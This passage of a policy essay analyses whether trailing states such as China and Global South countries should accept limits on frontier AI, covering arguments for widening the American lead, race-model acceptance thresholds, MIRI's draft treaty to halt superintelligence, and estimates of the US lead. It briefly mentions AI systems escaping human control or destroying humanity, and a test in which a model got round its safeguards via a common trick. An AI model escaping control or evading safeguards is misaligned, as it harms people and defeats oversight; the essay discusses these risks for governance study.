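Some WAICO members also use the organisation to oppose American policy. At its first summit, in Beijing in November, an Iranian diplomat demanded fair, affordable and non-discriminatory access to compute and AI models for all countries, and said that technological restrictions and unilateral coercive measures widen the gaps between countries. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports no offer to accept limits in exchange. The demand resembles Iran's 1995 complaint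 about nuclear export controls, but AI has no equivalent of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for Iran to invoke.

### Little to restrain

One criticism is that most of these countries have no frontier development to limit, so they would be asking for compensation for giving up something they do not have.

This argument is fairly strong against compensating developing countries, but weaker against giving them a say, because an AI system that escapes human control would also harm countries that had no part in making it. Abungu argues in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that these countries have their own reasons to take an interest. They may also bear some of the burden of enforcement, such as tighter chip licensing.

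People in these countries are not generally against restraint either. The Global South Alliance, a network of civil-society organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America, asked states to agree on "AI red lines" in its submission *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The alliance and another coalition later called for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of systems that gravely threaten human rights, including remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Devex in New Delhi, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down" (*The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*).

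Most of these proposals restrict particular uses of AI, so they would not preserve anyone's lead in capability. The two coalitions also want AI agreements to follow the environmental law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under that principle every state has duties, but those that contributed most to a problem and are most able to address it have heavier ones. Applied to frontier AI, it would put the strictest limits on the United States and then China. That would be a status rule like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, but one that favours the trailing states.

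### China's interest in the demand

China gains from the campaign for capacity. It drafted the 2024 resolution, founded WAICO and speaks alongside the Group of 77. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) quotes Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, who thinks Beijing wants the rest of the world to adopt Chinese models so that it has overseas markets for its technology. *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without formal authority over them. Support from developing countries also makes it look as if most of the world opposes American chip controls.

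Developing countries' demand for capacity is older than China's AI diplomacy. They were asking for technology transfer on better terms in the 1970s, when China had little advanced technology to offer. India, which is not a Chinese client, made similar requests the theme of the New Delhi summit. Four of the nine countries that joined the American declaration on AI supply chains in November (India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) belong to the Group of 77. The civil-society coalitions blame both American and Chinese corporations for dominating AI.

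China's interests could diverge from those of the other countries if states negotiated a limit. A rule that put China in a privileged class, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, would leave out most of the Group of 77. China would then have a frontier AI capability to protect that more than a hundred other countries in the "Group of 77 and China" lack.

### The size of the offers

The sums under discussion are small. Split evenly among the group's members, $3 billion would come to a little over $20 million each. If all of it went on construction at the lower Asia-Pacific prices, it would pay for 500 to 600 megawatts of data centres, or about four megawatts per country. Such estimates usually leave out the chips, which cost several times as much as the building. China's 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each developing country.

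Small amounts can still help if governments spend them on people. A regulator needs perhaps a few dozen specialists to test models and investigate accidents, and a university can share a modest cluster among many researchers. The South Centre's July statement asks for this ability to test, evaluate and verify AI systems. It also warns that access without the ability to use it is not inclusion. The Group of 77 wants to move beyond isolated training activities, and Xi's pledge of training places does not meet that standard, which the group had set ten days earlier.

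The small sums also weaken the claim that developing countries are demanding an unaffordable price for cooperation. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a dedicated fund to cover developing countries' costs. A leading state that wanted their support for a limit on AI could finance the whole AI fund fairly cheaply, but developing countries have not offered to sign a limit in return.

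### What they can give or withhold

The members of the Group of 77 have about two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. They can use these votes to create institutions, as they did with the panel despite American opposition, or to deny an agreement the Assembly's endorsement. But they cannot bind the United States or China, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are only recommendations.

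Data-centre sites could give developing countries more leverage. Any limit that relies on counting chips has to cover the places where developers might move them. A country outside the agreement could host a large cluster for a company that wanted to avoid the rules, so its participation would be valuable even if it had no AI developer. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, reject the assumption that the Global South can have only a marginal role in preventing an AI catastrophe, and single out India and Singapore as countries that could be fairly influential. This leverage would grow once the leading states had agreed on a limit, because a gap in its coverage could then hurt them. The leading states could respond by refusing to ship chips to countries that stayed out, which would turn a dispute over terms into a denial of inputs.

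Some developing countries have minerals that AI hardware needs. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda mine much of the world's tantalum, which manufacturers use in electronic components. The United States leads an initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of critical minerals and AI hardware. But a poor country that stopped exporting would lose revenue at once, while buyers would look for other suppliers. Minerals are probably more useful for winning investment from one of two rival customers than for blocking a treaty.

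The rivalry gives these countries some influence. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told Zheng that the real competition is over whose AI technology the Global South adopts. He thinks China has a significant advantage because its systems cost less and Huawei has already built much of the digital infrastructure in developing countries. China also wants wider recognition for WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

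Legitimacy is harder to trade, but Washington and Beijing both seem to want it. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the civil-society coalitions already say the emerging AI order lacks it. The two governments could negotiate a limit alone and bind their own companies without anyone else's approval, but they would need other governments' cooperation to inspect data centres abroad or if a new developer appeared in a third country.

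Developing countries could use this influence to secure specific commitments by negotiating over safety and capacity together. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate one by one. The roadmap would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and, in the same instrument, link governance to equitable access. A state could then offer to admit inspectors in exchange for a stated amount of compute, and each side could check whether the other had delivered.

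## The reply that limits should wait for a wider lead

Several American analysts accept that trailing states will resist limits and conclude that the United States should pull further ahead before it negotiates any. They treat China's objection as a bargaining position that Washington can change by making China's alternatives worse.

### McGuire's "maximum pressure"

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, makes the fullest case for waiting. He worked on arms control with Russia before joining Biden's National Security Council, where he led policy on AI and China and helped to design the October 2022 chip controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which came out just before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he argues that China's government worries mainly about falling further behind the United States, and much less about terrorists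 getting hold of a dangerous model. He writes that China is about eight months behind and thinks it can close the gap, so it will not sign anything that seriously slows it down. If it did sign, he argues, nobody could verify the agreement, and China would not fear reprisals for breaking it.

McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that China then keeps an agreement. It could tighten the controls and widen the gap. Or it could leave policy alone and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. He rejects the first option because it depends on China's goodwill, and the third because it would mean gambling on a disaster.

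McGuire calls the second "maximum pressure." Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them, or make their own with American technology. He thinks closing these loopholes could extend the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, because China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. He gives no calculation to show how the chip shortage would add that many months.

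The last step in the argument is that China would want an agreement once it saw a wide and growing gap and regarded American AI as a profound risk to its own security, because only an agreement could limit the United States. McGuire expects that China would then find even modest limits worth having. It would have little leverage over the terms, but it would be more likely to comply, because superior American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating. Talks could begin now, as long as they covered only safety and left out export controls.

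The earlier worked example supports this step. The follower loses ground every year under input denial, so a shared rate limit would protect it. But two years of denial would widen the gap from 10 points to 20, and the limit would freeze it there. The follower would accept a worse deal than the one it had refused, because the leader had made having no limit even worse. McGuire therefore grants the trailing state's main premise, that the terms of a limit depend on power. A Chinese official who thinks strong states use arms control to protect their advantages could cite him.

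McGuire's historical evidence fits a different option better. He credits the Cuban missile crisis for the first nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were signed in 1963, nine months after the crisis. He gives no example of a rival that gladly accepted limits because it had fallen further behind. The closest example is the Soviet Union's later concessions to the United States, but he reports that Chinese strategists think those concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

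A smaller scare has already had some effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software weaknesses, and declined to release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks between the US and Chinese governments. Washington got only talks, but it did not have to widen its lead first to get them.

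### Anthropic's case for a long lead

The day after McGuire's article, Anthropic published its own argument, *2028* (2026), which compares two possible versions of that year. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. In the other, the United States has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

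McGuire's argument is mostly about leverage. Anthropic also argues that democracies should lead, because the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that AI could take over that work. The company points to the facial recognition and biometric data that Chinese security agencies already use in Xinjiang.

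Anthropic also thinks a close race is itself dangerous, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

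Those results are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they do not show that a longer lead would make American companies more careful, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing each other. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a theoretical model in which extra competitors make a race more dangerous at low levels of capability but can make it safer at higher levels. The model varies the number of teams, not the size of the lead, so it mainly shows that the answer is less obvious than Anthropic assumes.

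The argument from democracy also offers little to trailing democracies such as India and Brazil. In Anthropic's preferred future, every leading developer is in the United States. The company writes that it may be possible to "lock in" a lead of one to two years. Xin Qiang used nearly the same phrase to describe what AI governance should not do.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this outcome. It sells frontier models, and in its preferred scenario Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) had already told a Senate subcommittee on the company's behalf that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible, mainly by restricting chips and the tools to make them. Chhabra co-led the American delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks, and Ding observes that several other former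 Biden officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic. McGuire reached much the same conclusion as a think-tank scholar, though he has a professional stake in the success of controls he helped to write.

### Rejecting limits at any gap

Other American writers would not negotiate limits however far ahead the United States was. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, recommend that Washington move as fast as possible and deny China the inputs it needs, without seeking China's cooperation. They give four main reasons:

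- American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China.
- China is behind, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down and it does not.
- Inspectors could not verify a limit, because one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no visible change in anyone's stock of weapons.
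- Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms control agreements, while the democracies that had signed kept their word or failed to respond.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, similarly argued that the United States should talk about safety but accept no binding limits, since other countries would use them to catch up or race ahead. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, took a similar position in September, saying that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

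Dodge and Hochberg believe that China strongly wants AI arms control, while McGuire believes it will resist any serious limit. Both could be right if Beijing favours rules that slow the leader and avoids those that would bind China. Their disagreement about cheating matters more. McGuire thinks a far stronger United States could catch violations, but Dodge and Hochberg claim that inspectors would have nothing to find. If so, a wider lead would not help.

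Their case for that claim is uneven. They admit that other governments knew about Germany's violations of Versailles but lacked the will to act, which is a failure of enforcement, not inspection. They also say that inspections and ceilings cannot work on computing time, yet they want strict controls on chips and cloud access, which require someone to track both. They could answer that denying China chips depends on controls at a few factories in friendly countries, whereas verification needs access inside China. That difference is real, but they concede that the present controls leak badly.

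Critics of waiting cite estimates that the West's control of key AI inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, American leverage will shrink, and a government that never negotiates will have no agreement in place when that happens.

The article calls for promoting American and allied industry. Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies, and the article does not say whether he still has money in the sector. It does disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the section that argues against verification and for controls on inputs. One author developed that section's ideas in conversation with the model.

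### How China might respond to pressure

Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which steps that one state takes to protect itself can look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less secure. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy 2026) describes a security dilemma over access to AI models. American officials began using export controls to decide who may have the most advanced models, partly because they suspected that Chinese users would use them to attack American infrastructure. China's leaders have the same fear about Americans. They are moving towards keeping the country's most capable models closed, and the authorities have told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models.

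McGuire's plan depends on this fear, because China has to feel seriously threatened before it will value a limit. But instead of negotiating, a frightened government might steal more technology, take greater risks with its own systems or, as Fearon's model suggests, act while it still can.

McGuire and the harder-line critics reply that a security dilemma assumes two states that mainly want to be safe. Dodge and Hochberg think China wants to remake the world order, in which case American restraint would only help it. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a Council on Foreign Relations debate with his colleague Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire said that Beijing sees the United States as its main adversary and already acts against it in cyberspace.

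Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2022 but now argues that, by treating China as the enemy, Washington gave up the chance to recruit it in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. On a recent visit to China, he found researchers and executives debating how to keep AI aligned with human intentions. McGuire answered that managing the technology jointly with China would be far riskier than having a large American lead, and that narrow cooperation can survive fierce competition. The United States and Russia, for example, quietly worked together on devices that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. But a limit on AI capability would reduce each side's military strength, which those devices did not do.

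The Trump administration tried something like McGuire's combination in November 2026, when it restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials said export controls were not up for negotiation and that Beijing saw them as another attempt to contain China. The two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but they announced no limit on capabilities.

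This was hardly a fair test of maximum pressure. The rule was too new to have widened any gap. A House committee also said the same week that the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline that the Council on Foreign Relations lists. But the rule did show that such pressure also affects other trailing states. The Los Angeles Times reports that it adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Washington thinks chips sold there are more likely to end up in the wrong hands. Singapore is on the list even though it is a partner in the American supply-chain declaration.

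Pressure may also speed up China's efforts to do without American technology, which have already led it to avoid the H200. Ding warns that controls could help China build an independent chip industry sooner, leaving Washington with less to withhold later. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that there is little evidence that China will catch up. Anthropic also cites a Chinese executive who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency.

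The case for waiting depends largely on how soon AI changes the balance of power. If that happens by 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the late 2030s comes too late to matter. Ding expects a much slower process, because electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies. He points out that Amodei earlier predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027. But Ding's historical cases may be a poor guide to cyberattacks, which a capable model can carry out before the whole economy has adopted it.

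### Whether a leader far ahead would negotiate

The American lead may already be large enough for talks. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), Bessent said during the May summit that the United States could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead". An opinion article in Townhall (2026) argued that the 2024 talks failed because Washington had no leverage, and that it now has some.

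McGuire does not say how wide a lead would be enough. He says tighter controls could achieve a lead of eighteen to twenty-four months, and he told Mallaby that the enduring aim of American policy should be to keep as large a lead as possible. A government that followed this advice would always have a reason to put off negotiating for another year.

With a wider lead, the United States might also see less need to negotiate. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States was leading in AI "by quite a bit". He usually argues against international rules on the grounds that they could hold the country back in its race with China, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic's paper, however, attributes governments' reluctance to regulate to close competition, which suggests that Trump's usual argument would be much weaker if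 China were two years behind.

That answer works better for American law than for a treaty. With a two-year lead, the United States could slow its own developers for a year or more without China's agreement. Amodei proposed something similar on a smaller scale in the autumn. China would benefit if a US slowdown made AI safer, but it would have no say in how long the slowdown lasted or what followed it.

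China also faces the commitment problem. McGuire, Dodge and Hochberg all recommend almost the same policy on chips today, which is to tighten every control. But once the lead is wide, McGuire would negotiate limits on American AI, while Dodge and Hochberg would refuse. China cannot tell now which advice a future president will take, and by then it would have less power to influence the choice.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem by not bargaining. Each country would share its methods for testing and securing models and adopt whatever it found useful, without making its own safety measures depend on the other's. They add that safety talks should not become a way of holding back Chinese AI. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises, but the plan would not limit frontier AI development.

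If the United States wants a limit later, it could make the offer more believable by settling some terms now, such as a date for negotiations and the conditions for lifting its controls. McGuire, however, wants export controls kept out of the talks. He argues that the two countries should not help each other build advanced AI, just as the Americans and Soviets did not help each other build nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, the controls would stay in place even after China had signed an agreement.

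## The reply that trailing states gain from limits

McGuire expects China to want a limit once American pressure has made its alternatives bad enough. Other writers think the alternatives are already bad. A trailing state that refuses a limit so that it can keep its chance of catching up would still share the damage from an AI catastrophe it did not cause. It might also fall behind for good if AI systems took over AI research.

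### Sharing the damage

In an ordinary technology race, the follower can gain by waiting, because it sees the leader's mistakes before it spends its own money. Tan (2025) points out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that waiting offers no such protection if the leader's mistake ruins everyone.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) applies this argument to Beijing. The think tank argues that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It thinks the party probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, because the party believes it controls its own companies. This is an inference about what Chinese leaders think, and the closest evidence in the report is Xi's call in Shanghai to keep AI "always under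 human control", which did not single out American companies.

### Falling behind for good

Trailing states can keep up today partly because the speed of human researchers limits progress everywhere. If AI systems did the research, progress would depend on how good a state's existing systems were and how many copies it could run. The leader would have an advantage in both, and each improvement would speed up the next.

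Suppose research speed doubles every six months once AI systems do most of the work, and the follower reaches that point eight months after the leader. The follower then makes the same progress eight months later. But at any given time the leader is working about two and a half times as fast, and the gap in capability doubles every six months. If the follower also has fewer chips and its research speed doubles more slowly, its lag in months grows too.

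Tan takes this to the extreme and assumes that whoever comes second in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do all human cognitive work) gets almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a winner could dominate the losers completely. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think the United States is unlikely ever to be the only country with very advanced AI. They argue that China has enough skilled engineers and that Washington can delay China's access to computing power but not prevent it. They add that diminishing returns on computing power keep the leader from widening its lead just by buying more chips.

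Brundage and Werner, writing in April 2025, drew their evidence from a decade in which people did the research. The main uncertainty is whether AI-led research would also run into diminishing returns. If it would, a trailing state has less to fear from refusing a limit.

If the trailing state would not catch up without a limit, it should want one early, because a limit agreed a year into the process would freeze a far larger gap than one agreed beforehand.

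### When a trailing state should accept

A trailing state should accept a limit if the frozen gap is worth at least as much to it as the expected result of racing on:

$$F \ge pE + cK + (1-p-c)B$$

Here $F$ is the value of the frozen gap, $E$ of reaching parity, $K$ of a catastrophe and $B$ of falling further behind. The state expects to reach parity with probability $p$, to suffer a catastrophe with probability $c$, and otherwise to fall further behind.

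Suppose, purely for illustration, that a trailing state values parity at 1, a frozen gap at 0.6, falling further behind at 0.2 and catastrophe at −2, and that the limit removes the risk of catastrophe entirely.

| Chance of parity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of falling further behind | Value of racing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.57 | Accept |
| 70% | 5% | 25% | 0.65 | Refuse |
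| 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.54 | Accept |

All three governments want the same things to the same degree, but they decide differently because they have different beliefs about their chances. With these values, a state accepts whenever $p \le 0.5 + 2.75c$, so each percentage point of catastrophe risk offsets 2.75 points of added chance of parity. A state that gives itself a 70% chance of catching up accepts once it puts the risk above about 7.3%. Above 13.3%, any state should accept, even one that is sure to catch up unless a catastrophe occurs.

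An apparent clash of interests may therefore be a disagreement about probabilities that evidence could at least partly settle. It also follows that the state closest to catching up is the hardest to persuade. McGuire's pressure would lower $p$, and a frightening accident would raise $c$. Compensation would raise $F$, and it need not be large. The government in the second row would accept if the leader added benefits worth 0.05.

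The result also depends on how bad the bad outcomes are. If catastrophe means human extinction, a value of −2 is surely too mild. At −10, the state with a 70% chance of parity accepts limits once the risk passes about 1.6%. Runaway divergence would make falling behind worse, perhaps −0.5 instead of 0.2, which would reduce the value of racing in the second row to 0.475.

But the limit has to reduce the risk enough. If it only cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the frozen gap would be worth 0.47 after allowing for the remaining danger, and the government in the third row would refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* likewise concludes that the more an agreement reduces the probability of catastrophe, the more stable it is once states have joined.

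### What race models add

Tan's model gives a much gloomier result. The cost of a shared catastrophe appears in every player's payoff whether they wait or deploy, so it cancels out of the decision. Players race no matter how large the disaster might be, and smaller accidents along the way do not stop them, because they can still win the prize.

Tan's players, by contrast, choose alone, in a race that has already begun. The state in the third row faces a 10% risk. If it stopped while the leader carried on, it would still face that risk and would otherwise fall behind. Stopping alone is therefore worth −0.02, compared with 0.54 for racing and 0.6 for a joint limit. So the state should sign a limit that binds the leader, but race if it expects the leader to cheat. American officials reason the same way about China. The Center for American Progress reports that Bessent said in September that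 the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

In other models, too, the outcome depends on whether restraint is mutual. According to Tan's summary, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round game between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two sides sabotage each other.

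Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the trailing state separately, as a "Laggard" facing a "Frontrunner". Each can pause, which removes the risk, or race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. If the Frontrunner pauses, the Laggard prefers to pause too when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)P - 1$$

where $C$ is the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, $W$ is the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), $s$ is the safety level when racing (0.85), $\sigma$ is uncertainty about the technology, and $P$ is the Frontrunner's chance of winning if both do the same.

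With winner-takes-all stakes and low uncertainty ($W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$), a Laggard that is level with the Frontrunner pauses if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. One that is hopelessly behind pauses only if it would be about 4.2 times as bad. This goes against McGuire's expectation that a wider gap would make China keener on limits, although a state that far behind would hardly improve its chances by racing. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7, for instance by sharing the benefits of AI, lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.6.

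However, the model leaves out the entrenchment objection. Like Gan's model, it assumes that a joint pause gives each side the same prospects as a race would. Under that assumption, pausing together is better for both sides, and the only problem is the temptation to cheat. The paper is also a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

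### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The proposal includes a full treaty text and defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

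The parties would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. For existing models, the parties would ban further training above 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

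By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper threshold, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. MIRI's team set the threshold low because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. For the same reason, the draft bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

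Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen such chips could complete a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years for one of 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and check that owners used them only for permitted work, such as running existing models.

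An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspecting a suspected secret site would also require consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself, but no other party could. The Council could amend the agreement without the other parties' votes.

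The agreement would have no end date, but the proposal suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), which could take decades. A state could withdraw on a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other parties could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if it then pursued superintelligence.

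### Who would keep an advantage

MIRI's team lists giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of its plan. That is partly right. The United States could no longer extend its lead by training larger models, but it would keep much of its present advantage.

States would keep the chips they own, and by the estimates given earlier the United States has several times as many as China. They could not use these chips for banned training, but they could run existing models on them for customers, companies and armies. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally be allowed, which would benefit China by reversing the American controls. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, so the United States could block them and keep China dependent on foreign chips. The ban on research into chip manufacturing might also stop China from developing its own equipment.

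Companies could keep using and selling models already trained above the threshold, but a country without such a model could not train an equivalent by the same methods. In practice this is a status rule that would privilege China, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but not Brazil. Brazil could download open-weight models and adapt them within the limit on further training, but it would depend on what others had released.

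Researchers would keep their knowledge, although they could not use it for restricted work. MIRI's team counted 2,164 contributors named in technical reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and 544 in those for the Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Companies credit people differently, so the ratio is rough, but the American side would probably have more experienced people if development resumed, though after decades many would have retired. The draft also requires parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers, which Beijing might see as an invitation to its scientists to defect.

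### What other states would get

The draft offers other states security and AI infrastructure but does not specify how much. Parties could own and import monitored AI chips, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-parties. The technical body could exempt safe applications, such as medical technology, from the training limits. An appendix adds a plan to pool resources so that countries could benefit from AI without a full programme of their own. States that still refused to join might face sanctions.

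MIRI's team thinks the United States and China will eventually need trailing states to take part. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years into a pause by both countries.

Most race models have only two players, but the acceptance condition can also cover a middle power. Suppose it has a 5% chance of parity, faces a 5% risk of catastrophe and values the frozen gap at 0.3 because it is further behind than China. Racing is worth 0.13 to it, so it should want a limit much more than China does. But it would get most of the safety benefit without signing, as long as the United States and China stopped racing. That gives it a reason to hold out for better terms, including a seat on the Council.

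### The trailing state's answers

A trailing state can object that the estimates of catastrophe come mostly from the leader's own experts. MIRI's draft quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and Amodei also wants to keep chips from China. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, describes the Chinese as inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he recalls that it took over a year to negotiate a joint statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

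The objection is only partly fair. MIRI's team also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian scientist, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and China's own safety framework warns of self-improving AI. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, not all of them American, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But most gave less than 10%, and the tipping point for a state with a 70% chance of parity was 7.3%. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% partly on such surveys. Respondents were also asked about the long-run outcome of AI that outperforms humans at everything, whereas a government needs to know how much of that risk a particular limit would remove.

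Direct evidence might persuade Beijing more than estimates do. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and answer their questions. Just before the September talks, Chinese state television had asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies too. A shared investigation could help with the first request, and outside audits of American laboratories could help with the second.

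The trailing state can also answer that a frozen gap would harm it even if no catastrophe happens, because the leader would keep its higher earnings and better cyberweapons. Under MIRI's draft, the freeze might last for decades. If the state valued the frozen gap at 0.5 instead of 0.6, it would refuse in all three rows of the table.

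## Whether a limit would in fact freeze the gap

To judge how much a frozen gap would matter, a trailing state needs to know how large the gap is and whether a limit would keep it at that size. Published estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from less than 3% to about eight months, partly because some are percentages and others are lengths of time.

### Measures of the American lead

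Government testers usually measure the lead in months. They find the American model that a new Chinese model roughly equals and count back to its release date. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and for a later Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. Epoch AI (2026) combines many tests into one index and compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer comparison on cyber tasks.

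News reports more often give the difference between two scores. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the difference from Stanford's index, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the one from a note by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the latest scores, which come from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

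| Source | Date in 2026 | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, in The Next Web | March | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
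| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October | LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles | 3% |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65 points to 47 |

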